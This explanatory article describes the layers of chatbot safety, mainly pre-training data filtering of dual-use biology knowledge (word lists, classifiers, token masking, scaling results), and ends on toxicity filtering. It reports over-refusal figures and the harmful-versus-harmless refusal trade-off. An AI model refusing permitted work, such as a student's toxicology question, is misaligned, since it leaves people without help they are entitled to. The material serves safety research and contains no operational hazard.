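# Safety instruction tuning and pre-training data filtering as layers of defence in chatbots

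## The layers of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model, which produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and the software and instructions that a company adds around it. Companies want their chatbots to be useful on almost any subject without helping anyone build a weapon or break into a computer. No single safeguard achieves this, so developers use several, called layers. They filter the text the model learns from, train the model to answer safely, give it written instructions that the user does not see, and check its input and output.

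Some layers change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine what the model computes. Others sit outside the weights, in the service that runs the model, and these can differ between chatbots that share a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two chatbots built on one model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everybody, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

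Researchers order the layers in different ways. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) sorts many safety methods by the stage at which a developer applies them, from data processing through pre-training and post-training to post-processing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) instead follows a request through an input layer, a model layer and an output layer. This second scheme puts training methods and system instructions together in the model layer. Sorting by stage separates them, which is useful because an operator can rewrite an instruction in minutes but cannot change the training.

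### How a chatbot is built

| Step | Who controls it | When it acts | Where it lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus and its filters | Developer | Before pre-training | In the weights, as knowledge present or missing |
| Pre-training | Developer | Once, over weeks or months | In the weights |
| Instruction tuning | Developer | After pre-training | In the weights |
| Preference training and reinforcement learning | Developer | Usually after instruction tuning | In the weights |
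| System prompt | Developer, or an operator building on the model | In every conversation | Outside the weights |
| Runtime filters | Whoever runs the service | On every message they cover | Outside the weights |

The corpus is the body of text from which the model learns, and it is too large for anyone to read before training. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company made Beam, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Reflection started with 245 billion web pages, had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates, and trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its safety filters at this stage removed sexual content and sensitive personal data. Reflection lists filters for individual harms as future work, so Beam's training data probably included a good deal of dual-use science, which can serve both legitimate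 work and serious harm. OpenAI also reports filtering public datasets for safety, in the summary of training content it published for its GPT-6 Astra model under the EU AI Act, but it does not describe what the filter removes.

In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of the corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. For Beam, this took about three weeks on 6,144 processors. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal from the corpus but has no particular tendency to give helpful answers. Given a question, it may well continue with four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another.

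Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning: the developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

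averaged over all the pairs. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the good answer, given the request and the answer so far. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes hardest where the model found the demonstrated answer surprising. Pre-training uses the same loss on ordinary text, with no division into request and answer. The formula has no term for harm. A refusal is one more answer to imitate, and the model learns to refuse only as widely, or as narrowly, as the examples lead it to.

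Safety tuning, the part of this training that deals with harmful or sensitive requests, can be a small share of the whole. Reflection trained one version of its model for safety and general conduct and later merged it with another trained for coding and reasoning. Safety data made up 1.6% of the examples and 0.18% of the tokens used to fine-tune the first version.

In preference training, a judge, who may be a person or another model, picks the better of two answers to the same request. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more probable than answers like the rejected one. Some developers train on these choices directly, while others first train a reward model to predict the judge's choice and express it as a score. Anthropic uses crowd workers to make such choices, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the model named above.

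In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from example answers. Each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a reward model, a judge with a rubric, or a program that checks whether code runs. For safety, Reflection used a judge that passed the model for answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, and failed it for doing the opposite.

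This method can only amplify what the model already does some of the time. In Reflection's approximation, the log-odds of a behaviour that appears in a share $\pi$ of the attempts change at a rate proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, multiplied by how much its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. With equal reward advantages, the log-odds of a behaviour that appears in half the attempts change about 25 times as fast as those of one that appears in 1% of them. The result therefore depends a good deal on which behaviours instruction tuning has already made common.

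Anyone running the service can adjust the layers that come after training without changing the model. The system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation, is useful for repairs because it is quick to edit. When tests of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed weaker responses about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic largely addressed this by updating the prompt on its claude.ai site and left the fix in training to future releases. Runtime filters, which may be word lists or classifiers (smaller models that sort text into categories), check the user's input, the model's output or both.

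### One question through the stack

Suppose a user asks why some organophosphate insecticides are far more poisonous to people than others, and what in the molecule makes the difference. A student of crop protection might need the answer for an exam. But nerve agents belong to the same chemical family, so someone taking a first step towards a weapon could ask the same question in the same words.

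The first layer to affect a chatbot's answer to a student's question about nerve agents is the pre-training data filter, which the developer applied months before the student asked. If the filter removed only documents on making nerve agents, the model was still trained on toxicology textbooks and can explain the general principle. A coarser filter that removed every document mentioning nerve agents would have removed many of those textbooks too. The student would then get a vague or mistaken answer, with no sign that anything had been withheld.

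Instruction tuning determines whether the model explains, declines, or does something in between. If the training examples answer similar questions at textbook level but decline follow-up requests for a recipe, the model should do the same here. If questions about poison are nearly always refused in the examples, the model may learn to turn the student away. In reinforcement learning, much depends on whether the developer's policy labels the question harmless or harmful. If the label is harmless, every refusal loses reward, and if it is harmful, every answer does. Sensible policy writers might disagree about a borderline question, and training will reinforce whichever view the policy adopts.

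The next layer is the system prompt. An agricultural college running a tutoring service could use it to say that its users study pesticides, which makes the model more likely to answer fully. A homework service for children could instruct the same model to keep to school chemistry.

The runtime filters may stop the question before the model starts to reply. A word list containing "organophosphate" would block it. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 report from the publisher DeepLearning.AI, described how Claude Fable 5 used classifiers to flag requests related to chemistry, among other fields. The service could then refuse the request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tell the user about the switch. Two months later Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Toxicology remained among the barred kinds of dual-use work, according to *Anthropic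 loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), so the student's question might still have been blocked. If the question did reach the model, an output filter could stop the reply if it went into detail about more lethal compounds.

A chatbot's answer can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make its refusals more conservative, and extend them to more dual-use topics, for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two users could therefore get different answers to the insecticide question from the same model weights.

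### What the model knows, what it tends to do, what the service lets through

A chatbot may fail to give a dangerous answer because the model lacks the information, because the model has been trained to decline, or because the service blocks the answer before it reaches the user. The three can look much the same to the user, but different attacks work against each, and a test of one can provide almost no evidence about another.

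Knowledge here means the information and skill that someone could extract from the weights if the model did not refuse. Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with viruses of biosecurity concern. This was the highest score among the 13 open models that Reflection compared, though the top five were within a point of one another. A score of 31% is enough to exceed that of the median expert. In Reflection's separate tests of conduct, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. Safety tuning had made Beam inclined to withhold help but had left it with a great deal of relevant knowledge.

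Developers deliberately separate the model from its safeguards when they test for danger. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, to see what a model can do when it does not refuse. It also tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so those scores measure how the model itself responds, with or without a system prompt, and understate the protection around the finished product.

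The layers overlap somewhat. Post-training can add skill, some training methods try to suppress knowledge already in the weights, and the tone of the corpus may affect the model's conduct. The system prompt lies outside the weights but works only because training has disposed the model to follow it. Training can also limit that obedience. Reflection, for example, ranked safety as a principle that no system, developer or user message should override. The distinction still matters in practice, because someone who downloads a model's weights gets its knowledge and disposition but none of the original service.

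### Two kinds of error

Every layer can let harm through, and every layer can block harmless use. A corpus filter may miss a dangerous document or discard a useful one. Filters can easily discard useful technical text. Reflection found that a widely used set of quality rules, unrelated to safety, would have deleted 80% to 88% of the tokens in the specialist web text that Reflection chose to keep. A trained model may also decline a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal. Beam answered 81.5% of harmless requests and refused or steered away from the other 18.5%. It also failed to turn away 11.1% of harmful requests.

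Neither rate means much alone, since a chatbot that refuses everything never helps a criminal. The rates also need weighing against how often each kind of request arrives. On its own, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful single-message requests and refused none of the benign ones on sensitive subjects. With the claude.ai system prompt the first figure rose to 99.53%, and refusals of benign requests rose to 0.34%. Now suppose a million requests on such subjects, of which 1% are harmful. The system prompt would cut the harmful responses from 533 to 47, and about 3,400 people with legitimate questions would get a refusal they would not otherwise have got. That looks like a good bargain if the harms are grave and a poor one if they are slight. (The proportions are invented, and real traffic is unlikely to resemble a test set.)

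The counts depend on the grader too. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many responses like this, including ones that discouraged drug use. A public-health worker might have judged some of them acceptable.

Developers often reduce harmful answers only by increasing refusals of harmless requests, or the reverse. During reinforcement learning, the version of Beam trained for safety improved its refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but its willingness to answer harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The later merging step partly reversed both changes, lowering refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raising willingness to answer harmless ones by 9.9%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows the same trade-off. In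 tests without production safeguards, the model had the highest rate of helping with benign and dual-use security tasks among the models compared, but also the lowest rate of refusing malicious ones.

A more capable model can improve the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. When Reflection enlarged its safety-trained model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and kept the data and training recipe the same, over-refusals fell by 48.7%, while performance on harmful requests worsened slightly, by 3.1%.

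Every layer misses some harm and raises some false alarms, so developers combine several, a practice that safety engineers call defence in depth. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of pre-training data filtering, also calls it the Swiss cheese model, in which every slice has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Major laboratories have increasingly converged on this approach, according to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), and OpenAI describes its own stack as trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection and disruption of threats. The layers provide less protection than their number suggests when one trick can get past several of them, and each layer adds false alarms.

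## Removing dangerous knowledge from the training text

Developers who filter the pre-training corpus hope to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model's weights, so that clever prompts can't draw it out later. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the main reason to act this early is that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and researchers have found it hard to remove afterwards. By the middle of 2025 several large developers had mentioned using such filters, but none had published exactly what they removed or how well it worked. Two research teams published filtering experiments that August.

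### A word list and a small classifier

*Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, reports the more detailed experiment. They used biological weapons as their example and trained the same model from scratch several times, with and without the text they wanted to remove. This is the cleanest way to learn what a filter does, but it is expensive. The pre-training runs were done under a $476,000 compute contract.

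The team wanted to remove "proxy" knowledge, meaning published virology, genetics and laboratory technique that researchers can handle safely but that overlaps with what a weapon maker would need. They turned for examples to WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of this kind of knowledge. Its makers also collected 24,453 biology papers on such topics.

Filtering starts with a word list. The team had Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the papers and then check that each term, on its own, related to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Many are predictable, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola. Others are everyday laboratory vocabulary, such as "bioinformatics" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme used to copy DNA.

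A document with fewer than two listed terms goes straight into the training set. This simple string matching handles 91.58% of the pre-training documents with very little compute. The other 8.42% can go to a second stage, a ModernBERT-Large classifier with about 400 million parameters. The team trained it on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. Some were papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so that the classifier would not learn to recognise only the style of a journal. The classifier scores each chunk of a long document from 0 to 1 and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above the team's low threshold of 0.0105.

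The language models have 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on a final 50 billion with much more science and question-and-answer material. O'Brien's team compared two main filters:

- The strong filter does without the classifier and discards every document with two listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final stage.
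- The weak filter treats the web text in the same way but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The team filled the gap with documents that the word list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the mixture about the same.

Filtering took little compute compared with training. Using both stages on the whole corpus would add 0.83% to the training compute, and the weak filter added 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% went on generating example documents for the classifier, and the compute for that step should not grow with the corpus.

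The word-list filter needed little compute, but it raised many false alarms. In a test that included web pages, it caught 98% of the target documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it caught were targets (its precision). Its precision was probably much lower on the open web. Llama 3.3 labelled about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged and, by the paper's counts, found proxy knowledge in only about 8,500 of them (11%).

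The classifier helped, but the weak filter still made some odd mistakes. It removed from the final stage a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. Losing a basketball article hardly matters, but similar mistakes with immunology papers could matter a good deal, and the filter also removed a study of why the body rejects transplanted lungs.

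### Repairing the test

O'Brien's team measured the effect of filtering with the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 questions with four options each. Random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest option scores 46%, presumably because the question writers spelled out the right answers more fully than the wrong ones. The team also gave three capable models the options without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. A filtered model could therefore do quite well on the original test with no knowledge of biology, which would make the filter look weaker than it was.

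The team repaired the test in two ways. First, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868 that were harder to guess. Second, they made a 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the options side by side. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice.

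| Accuracy (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Only the 405 guessable questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| Only the 868 remaining questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Options not shown together | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

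The filtered models still score around 40% on the original test, but much of that comes from guessing. When the options are hidden, the model with the strong filter does no better than chance. On the 868 repaired questions, both filters remove about half of the margin over chance. By these measures, the strong filter removed either half of the knowledge or nearly all of it, depending on the test used.

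Filtering had little effect on the general scores. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it. The weak filter's higher average is probably not a real gain, because it comes mainly from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the team's filtered models differed by up to seven points.

O'Brien's team tested whether the filter had made the models worse at multiple-choice questions in general by removing quiz-like documents. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the repaired questions and the gap between them remained, which suggests that the filtered model had less knowledge.

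Besides filtering, the team tried adding false biology to the training text. A model rewrote the WMDP papers with errors, some subtle and some absurd. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and in several tests it raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

### A third of a small margin

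Anthropic's experiment covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) first compared ways to recognise a harmful document. Counting dangerous names from a list took the least computation. fastText, a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words, took slightly more. A third method compared an ordinary language model with one trained heavily on harmful text. If the second model predicted a document much better than the first, the document was probably harmful. The team also trained a small language model on labelled examples, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, written rules and asked it to flag violations.

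They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they created some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions from MMLU and a version without safeguards answer questions from WMDP. On these synthetic documents, the prompted Claude had the highest F1 score, 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The small trained model scored 0.94.

Running Claude over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team had the small model scan everything and tried adding Claude as a second check on the documents it flagged. This worked worse than the small model alone, and filtering slightly raised the new model's score for harmful knowledge instead of lowering it. Scores on synthetic documents were therefore a poor guide to choosing a filter. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that real web pages differ from tidy synthetic answers to exam questions,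 so the first test may have measured the wrong skill. The other is that the line between harmful and harmless text may be too subtle to put into written rules, whereas a trained classifier can learn it from examples.

The team settled on the small trained model alone. They then trained two medium-sized language models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one filtered and one not. On WMDP questions the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% relative reduction, which comes from counting only the part of each score above the 25% that blind guessing would earn:

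$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67.$$

The unfiltered model would get 33.7% of questions right and the filtered model 30.8%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The filtered model therefore lost 2.9 percentage points, or about 33% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the difference is probably real, but the 33% could easily be 28% or 39%.

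The unfiltered model's score of 33.7% also means that it knew very little to begin with. Always choosing the longest option on WMDP's biology questions gives a higher score, 46%. The same calculation for O'Brien's weak filter, on the repaired questions, gives a reduction of 51%. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the models, corpora and questions differ.

At the threshold it chose, Anthropic saw no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. When the team made the filter more aggressive, performance fell mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

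### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Dangerous text often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the dangerous text or remove the harmless text with it. Models can learn from even short passages. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field.

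To decide which tokens are medical, Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, each of which tends to respond to one theme. One Claude model wrote a short description of every feature, and another picked out the medical ones, of which about 600 were reliable enough to use. A token is labelled medical if it strongly activates at least two of these features. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate at least one of them, until no more tokens qualify. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" is therefore labelled, not only "catheter".

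Running this process over a whole corpus would take far too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample of 8.2 million tokens and trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term. It has 224 million parameters and reached an F1 score of 0.89, better than the larger ModernBERT model that O'Brien's team had used.

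There are two ways to remove a token once it has a label. In loss masking the token stays in the text, but the model gets no training signal for predicting it. The usual pre-training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical tokens as context for the words that follow, so it can learn something about them indirectly. The stricter method, removal, also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder. That closes the indirect route and leaves holes in the sentences.

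Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well the models predicted medical text. They express the damage from filtering as a compute slowdown. In the largest model, removing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning an unfiltered model could have reached the same poor level with less than one seven-thousandth of the training compute. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30. The exact figure of 7,000 is somewhat uncertain because the smallest and largest models differ by a factor of only roughly 900 in training compute, so the figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' trend line below the smallest of them.

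The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On common health questions, the models with token filtering gave correct answers a tenth or a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model (the paper gives both figures). One of these models wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Filtering slightly lowered scores on biology but not on other subjects. For any given loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

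These results are impressive, but medicine is only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It has its own vocabulary and journals, and a fairly clear boundary that a classifier can learn. Weapons knowledge is harder to separate because it overlaps with virology and chemistry, where the same sentence may help both a vaccine maker and a weapon maker. A model of 1.8 billion parameters is also tiny by current standards. Reflection's Beam, with 501 billion, is nearly 300 times as large.

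### What the filter misses

No classifier catches everything, and a few missed documents may be enough to teach a model what the filter was supposed to remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to be removed. When they let even a small share of the Spanish stories through, the filtered model's ability to predict Spanish text recovered quickly.

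A larger experiment had a similar result. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of 800 million parameters on general text plus small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They then tested a case where only half of the documents had labels and the filter let the rest through. The filter gave little protection, because on the subjects it was meant to remove, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training.

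Rathi and Radford also found that when they flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, the first few errors did the most harm. They found that filtering far more aggressively than seems necessary partly remedies this. An aggressive filter discards nearly all of the target text and a smaller share of everything else. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, though it performs somewhat worse on all of them. O'Brien's word list reflects the same choice, with 98% recall and many false alarms.

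However, that 98% comes from a test made largely of scientific papers, rewritten papers and English web pages. The team trained its classifier only on English, and nobody knows how much proxy knowledge such a filter would miss in a corpus with dozens of languages. Casper and colleagues add that larger models, which learn more from each example, may need more extensive filtering.

Shilov and colleagues propose a way to handle missed documents. They set aside a small part of the network for the forbidden subject. During training, labelled documents on that subject can change only the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero afterwards. Unlabelled documents can change any weight, but those on the forbidden subject mostly change the reserved ones, which already respond to that subject. In a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology knowledge than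 filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it slowed general learning by about 6%. Roland's team used a related method, with a separate removable module for each subject. With half the labels missing, their model did about as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through its training, while a filtered model matched one 85% of the way through.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves hazardous sentences in the training text and puts a special marker in front of each, so that the model can learn to recognise what it should later refuse. The paper argues that hazardous and benign science share too much vocabulary and too many concepts to separate. Marking keeps the related benign science in the text, but the hazardous knowledge stays in the model's weights, so protection depends on the refusals.

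### What a quiz can show

Nearly all of these results come from multiple-choice questions or from measures of how well a model predicts text. Neither is the same as helping somebody make a weapon, which would take weeks of planning, troubleshooting and practical judgement. O'Brien's team acknowledges that WMDP measures knowledge of facts related to biological risk, and the team does not claim to have measured the risk itself.

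A quiz score could understate or overstate how dangerous a model is. A model that fails the quiz might still be able to reason through a laboratory problem. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for tokens about medicine, but that a model may also get better at medicine from passages on statistics or chemistry, which no medical filter would catch. A model that passes the quiz, meanwhile, may be of no practical use to anyone. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 33.7%, yet it seems unlikely to have been dangerous.

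Better tests exist, such as the test on laboratory work with viruses that Reflection ran on Beam. But models with a few billion parameters would probably score so low on them, with or without filtering, that the comparison wouldn't mean much. Until somebody filters the training data for a much larger model and publishes the results, the quizzes are the best evidence available.

### Do the results hold for larger models?

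Filtering may stop working as models grow, for two reasons. A larger model needs fewer examples to learn a fact, so it learns more from each dangerous document the filter misses. It may also work out the missing knowledge from harmless text, as scientists once did with the dangerous parts of biology. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which language models pieced together general knowledge from scattered hints in their training data, and they ask whether unsafe skills could emerge from text that every filter would approve.

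So far, the evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models. Roland's team trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with the dangerous subjects always making up about 1% of the data. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. They suggest that a small model improves at cybersecurity mostly by improving at English, which it can learn from any text, while a large model has already mastered English and can only improve further by learning from cybersecurity documents.

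Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in a different kind of model. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering reduced performance on viruses more in the larger models and had almost no effect on performance on other proteins.

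The damage was uneven, though. Filtering made the largest filtered model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but barely worse for the family that includes influenza. Retroviruses were the only family for which the team could be confident of any loss. The average loss therefore overstates how much filtering reduced the model's ability to predict the effects of influenza mutations.

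A widening gap also does not mean that a filtered model stays ignorant. Suppose that a model's loss on the removed subject falls with training compute $C$ as $C^{-\alpha}$ without a filter and as $C^{-\beta}$ with one, where $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$ and the two curves start together at $C = 1$. An unfiltered model matches the filtered one with compute $C^{\beta/\alpha}$, so the slowdown is

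$$\frac{C}{C^{\beta/\alpha}} = C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, then a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times as large. The filtered model's loss still falls over the same range, so it keeps getting better at the forbidden subject. Maiwald's models behaved this way. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models made 36% as much progress as the unfiltered models in predicting viral mutations. A large gap between the filtered and unfiltered models would not stop a weapon maker if the filtered model were good enough.

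Nobody has published a comparable experiment at the scale of frontier models. Roland's team trained only one model of each kind at their two largest sizes, and Beam is 100 times as large as the biggest of them. Their text on dangerous subjects also came from specialist archives and was already labelled, unlike the text in a real corpus. Rathi and Radford themselves raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and then less effective, once models can learn a dangerous skill from a few missed examples or from documents they retrieve with a search tool.

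### How precise can a filter be?

For the developer of a frontier model, the main objection to filtering is that it can make the model less useful. If the filter removes only documents directly about weapons, a capable model may lose very little dangerous ability, because most of what a weapon maker needs is ordinary virology, chemistry and laboratory technique. If the filter removes those subjects too, the model becomes much less useful to scientists. A classifier that checks the model's inputs or outputs could handle the same risk while taking less away from other users. The developer can also retrain the classifier when a new attack appears, while correcting a mistake in the corpus may require training the model again from the start.

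Several findings support this objection. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI tried filtering on its open-weight model gpt-oss and found it ineffective. They also conclude from the studies so far that removing whole fields of science or engineering is a more durable safeguard than removing niche topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. But broader filtering also removes more useful science.

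Discarding text may also become a greater loss for developers. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters for quality, not safety, but it finds that models with abundant compute and too little data benefit even from documents whose words have been randomly shuffled. A developer in that position would lose useful training text by applying O'Brien's strong filter, which removes 8% of documents, most of them harmless.

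Supporters of filtering can answer that nobody has tried very hard, at least in public. Developers seldom report how much text they removed or how much compute they used to find it, so a failure like that of gpt-oss may be due more to the particular filter than to filtering in general. How the filtering is done also matters. O'Brien's team replaced the documents it removed with harmless science, and the model with the weak filter lost almost nothing on MMLU. A developer who only deleted the documents might have got a worse result and blamed filtering itself.

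The favourable results are limited because they come from models that knew little science even without filtering. O'Brien's unfiltered model scored 45% on MMLU. On the original WMDP biology questions it scored 53%, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1, an open model of similar size. The team had stopped training once its model passed 50%. Even unfiltered, it was too weak for a virologist to rely on. Its general scores held up after filtering, which is encouraging for a student with textbook questions, but this cannot show whether a frontier model could lose its dangerous knowledge and remain useful to a research laboratory. On present evidence, the objection looks stronger for the most capable models, whose developers can add other safeguards, and weaker for smaller ones whose users mostly need textbook science.

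Developers might avoid part of the trade-off by offering two versions of a model. Few people need advanced virology from a chatbot, and those who do could register. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. The developer could make the second by training the filtered model on the missing text instead of starting from scratch. The removable modules developed by Roland and colleagues would reduce the training further. In their experiments, one training run produced five different combinations of knowledge, while filtering needed five runs. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos already share a model but have different safeguards, and with removable modules such a pair could also contain different knowledge. Roland and colleagues expect that using the modules in a production model would take a lot of engineering, and they do not yet know whether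 the knowledge would stay separate after instruction tuning.

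## Removing toxic text and accounts of misbehaving AI

Developers also filter the corpus to change how a model behaves. Many remove abuse and pornography, and researchers have tried removing stories about AI systems that deceive or rebel. This differs from removing virology, because insulting someone takes no rare facts, and a model trained only on polite text still learns most of the words it would need. Some users will also write abusive messages, and a chatbot has to recognise abuse to respond sensibly. A filter could therefore make the base model better behaved but the chatbot worse, so developers need to judge it by how the chatbot behaves after post-training.

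### Word lists and their side effects

Early filters were crude. Google's C4, a 2019 web corpus used to train many later models, originally excluded every page containing a word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". This kind of filter can remove sexual health leaflets along with pornography, and articles about a slur along with text that uses it as one.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods those reports described. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups that suffer discrimination more under-represented in the data, probably because people who belong to such a group, or write about it, often have to mention the abuse it faces.

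Classifiers make fewer mistakes than word lists. The Perspective API, a widely used classifier, was trained on forum comments that people had rated for insults, threats and profanity. It gives any text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. It still labels some neutral text as toxic, and its scores reflect the raters' opinions.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, used these scores to test how toxicity filtering affects a model. They trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on C4 with more or less of the toxic text removed, then fine-tuned each version to recognise toxic language and to answer questions. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising it. With the strictest filter, which kept 61% of the text, question answering got 2.7% worse on average.

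Some of that loss may come from training on less text, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. But they also tried a reverse filter, which removed the 8% of text that scored as least toxic, and question answering improved by 1.7% despite the smaller training set. Models trained with reverse filters also recognised toxicity best on every test.

Toxic text can also be well written. Books scored high for quality, but also for toxicity because many contain strong language and sex. When the team left books out of another corpus, toxic output fell by about 6% and recognition of toxicity fell by about 1%.

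### Training on 4chan

A weaker grasp of toxicity is a problem for a company that uses a model to moderate a forum. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also makes a model harder to train to behave well. They used C4 as clean text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse, varying 4chan's share of the corpus from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so no model lost any clean text.

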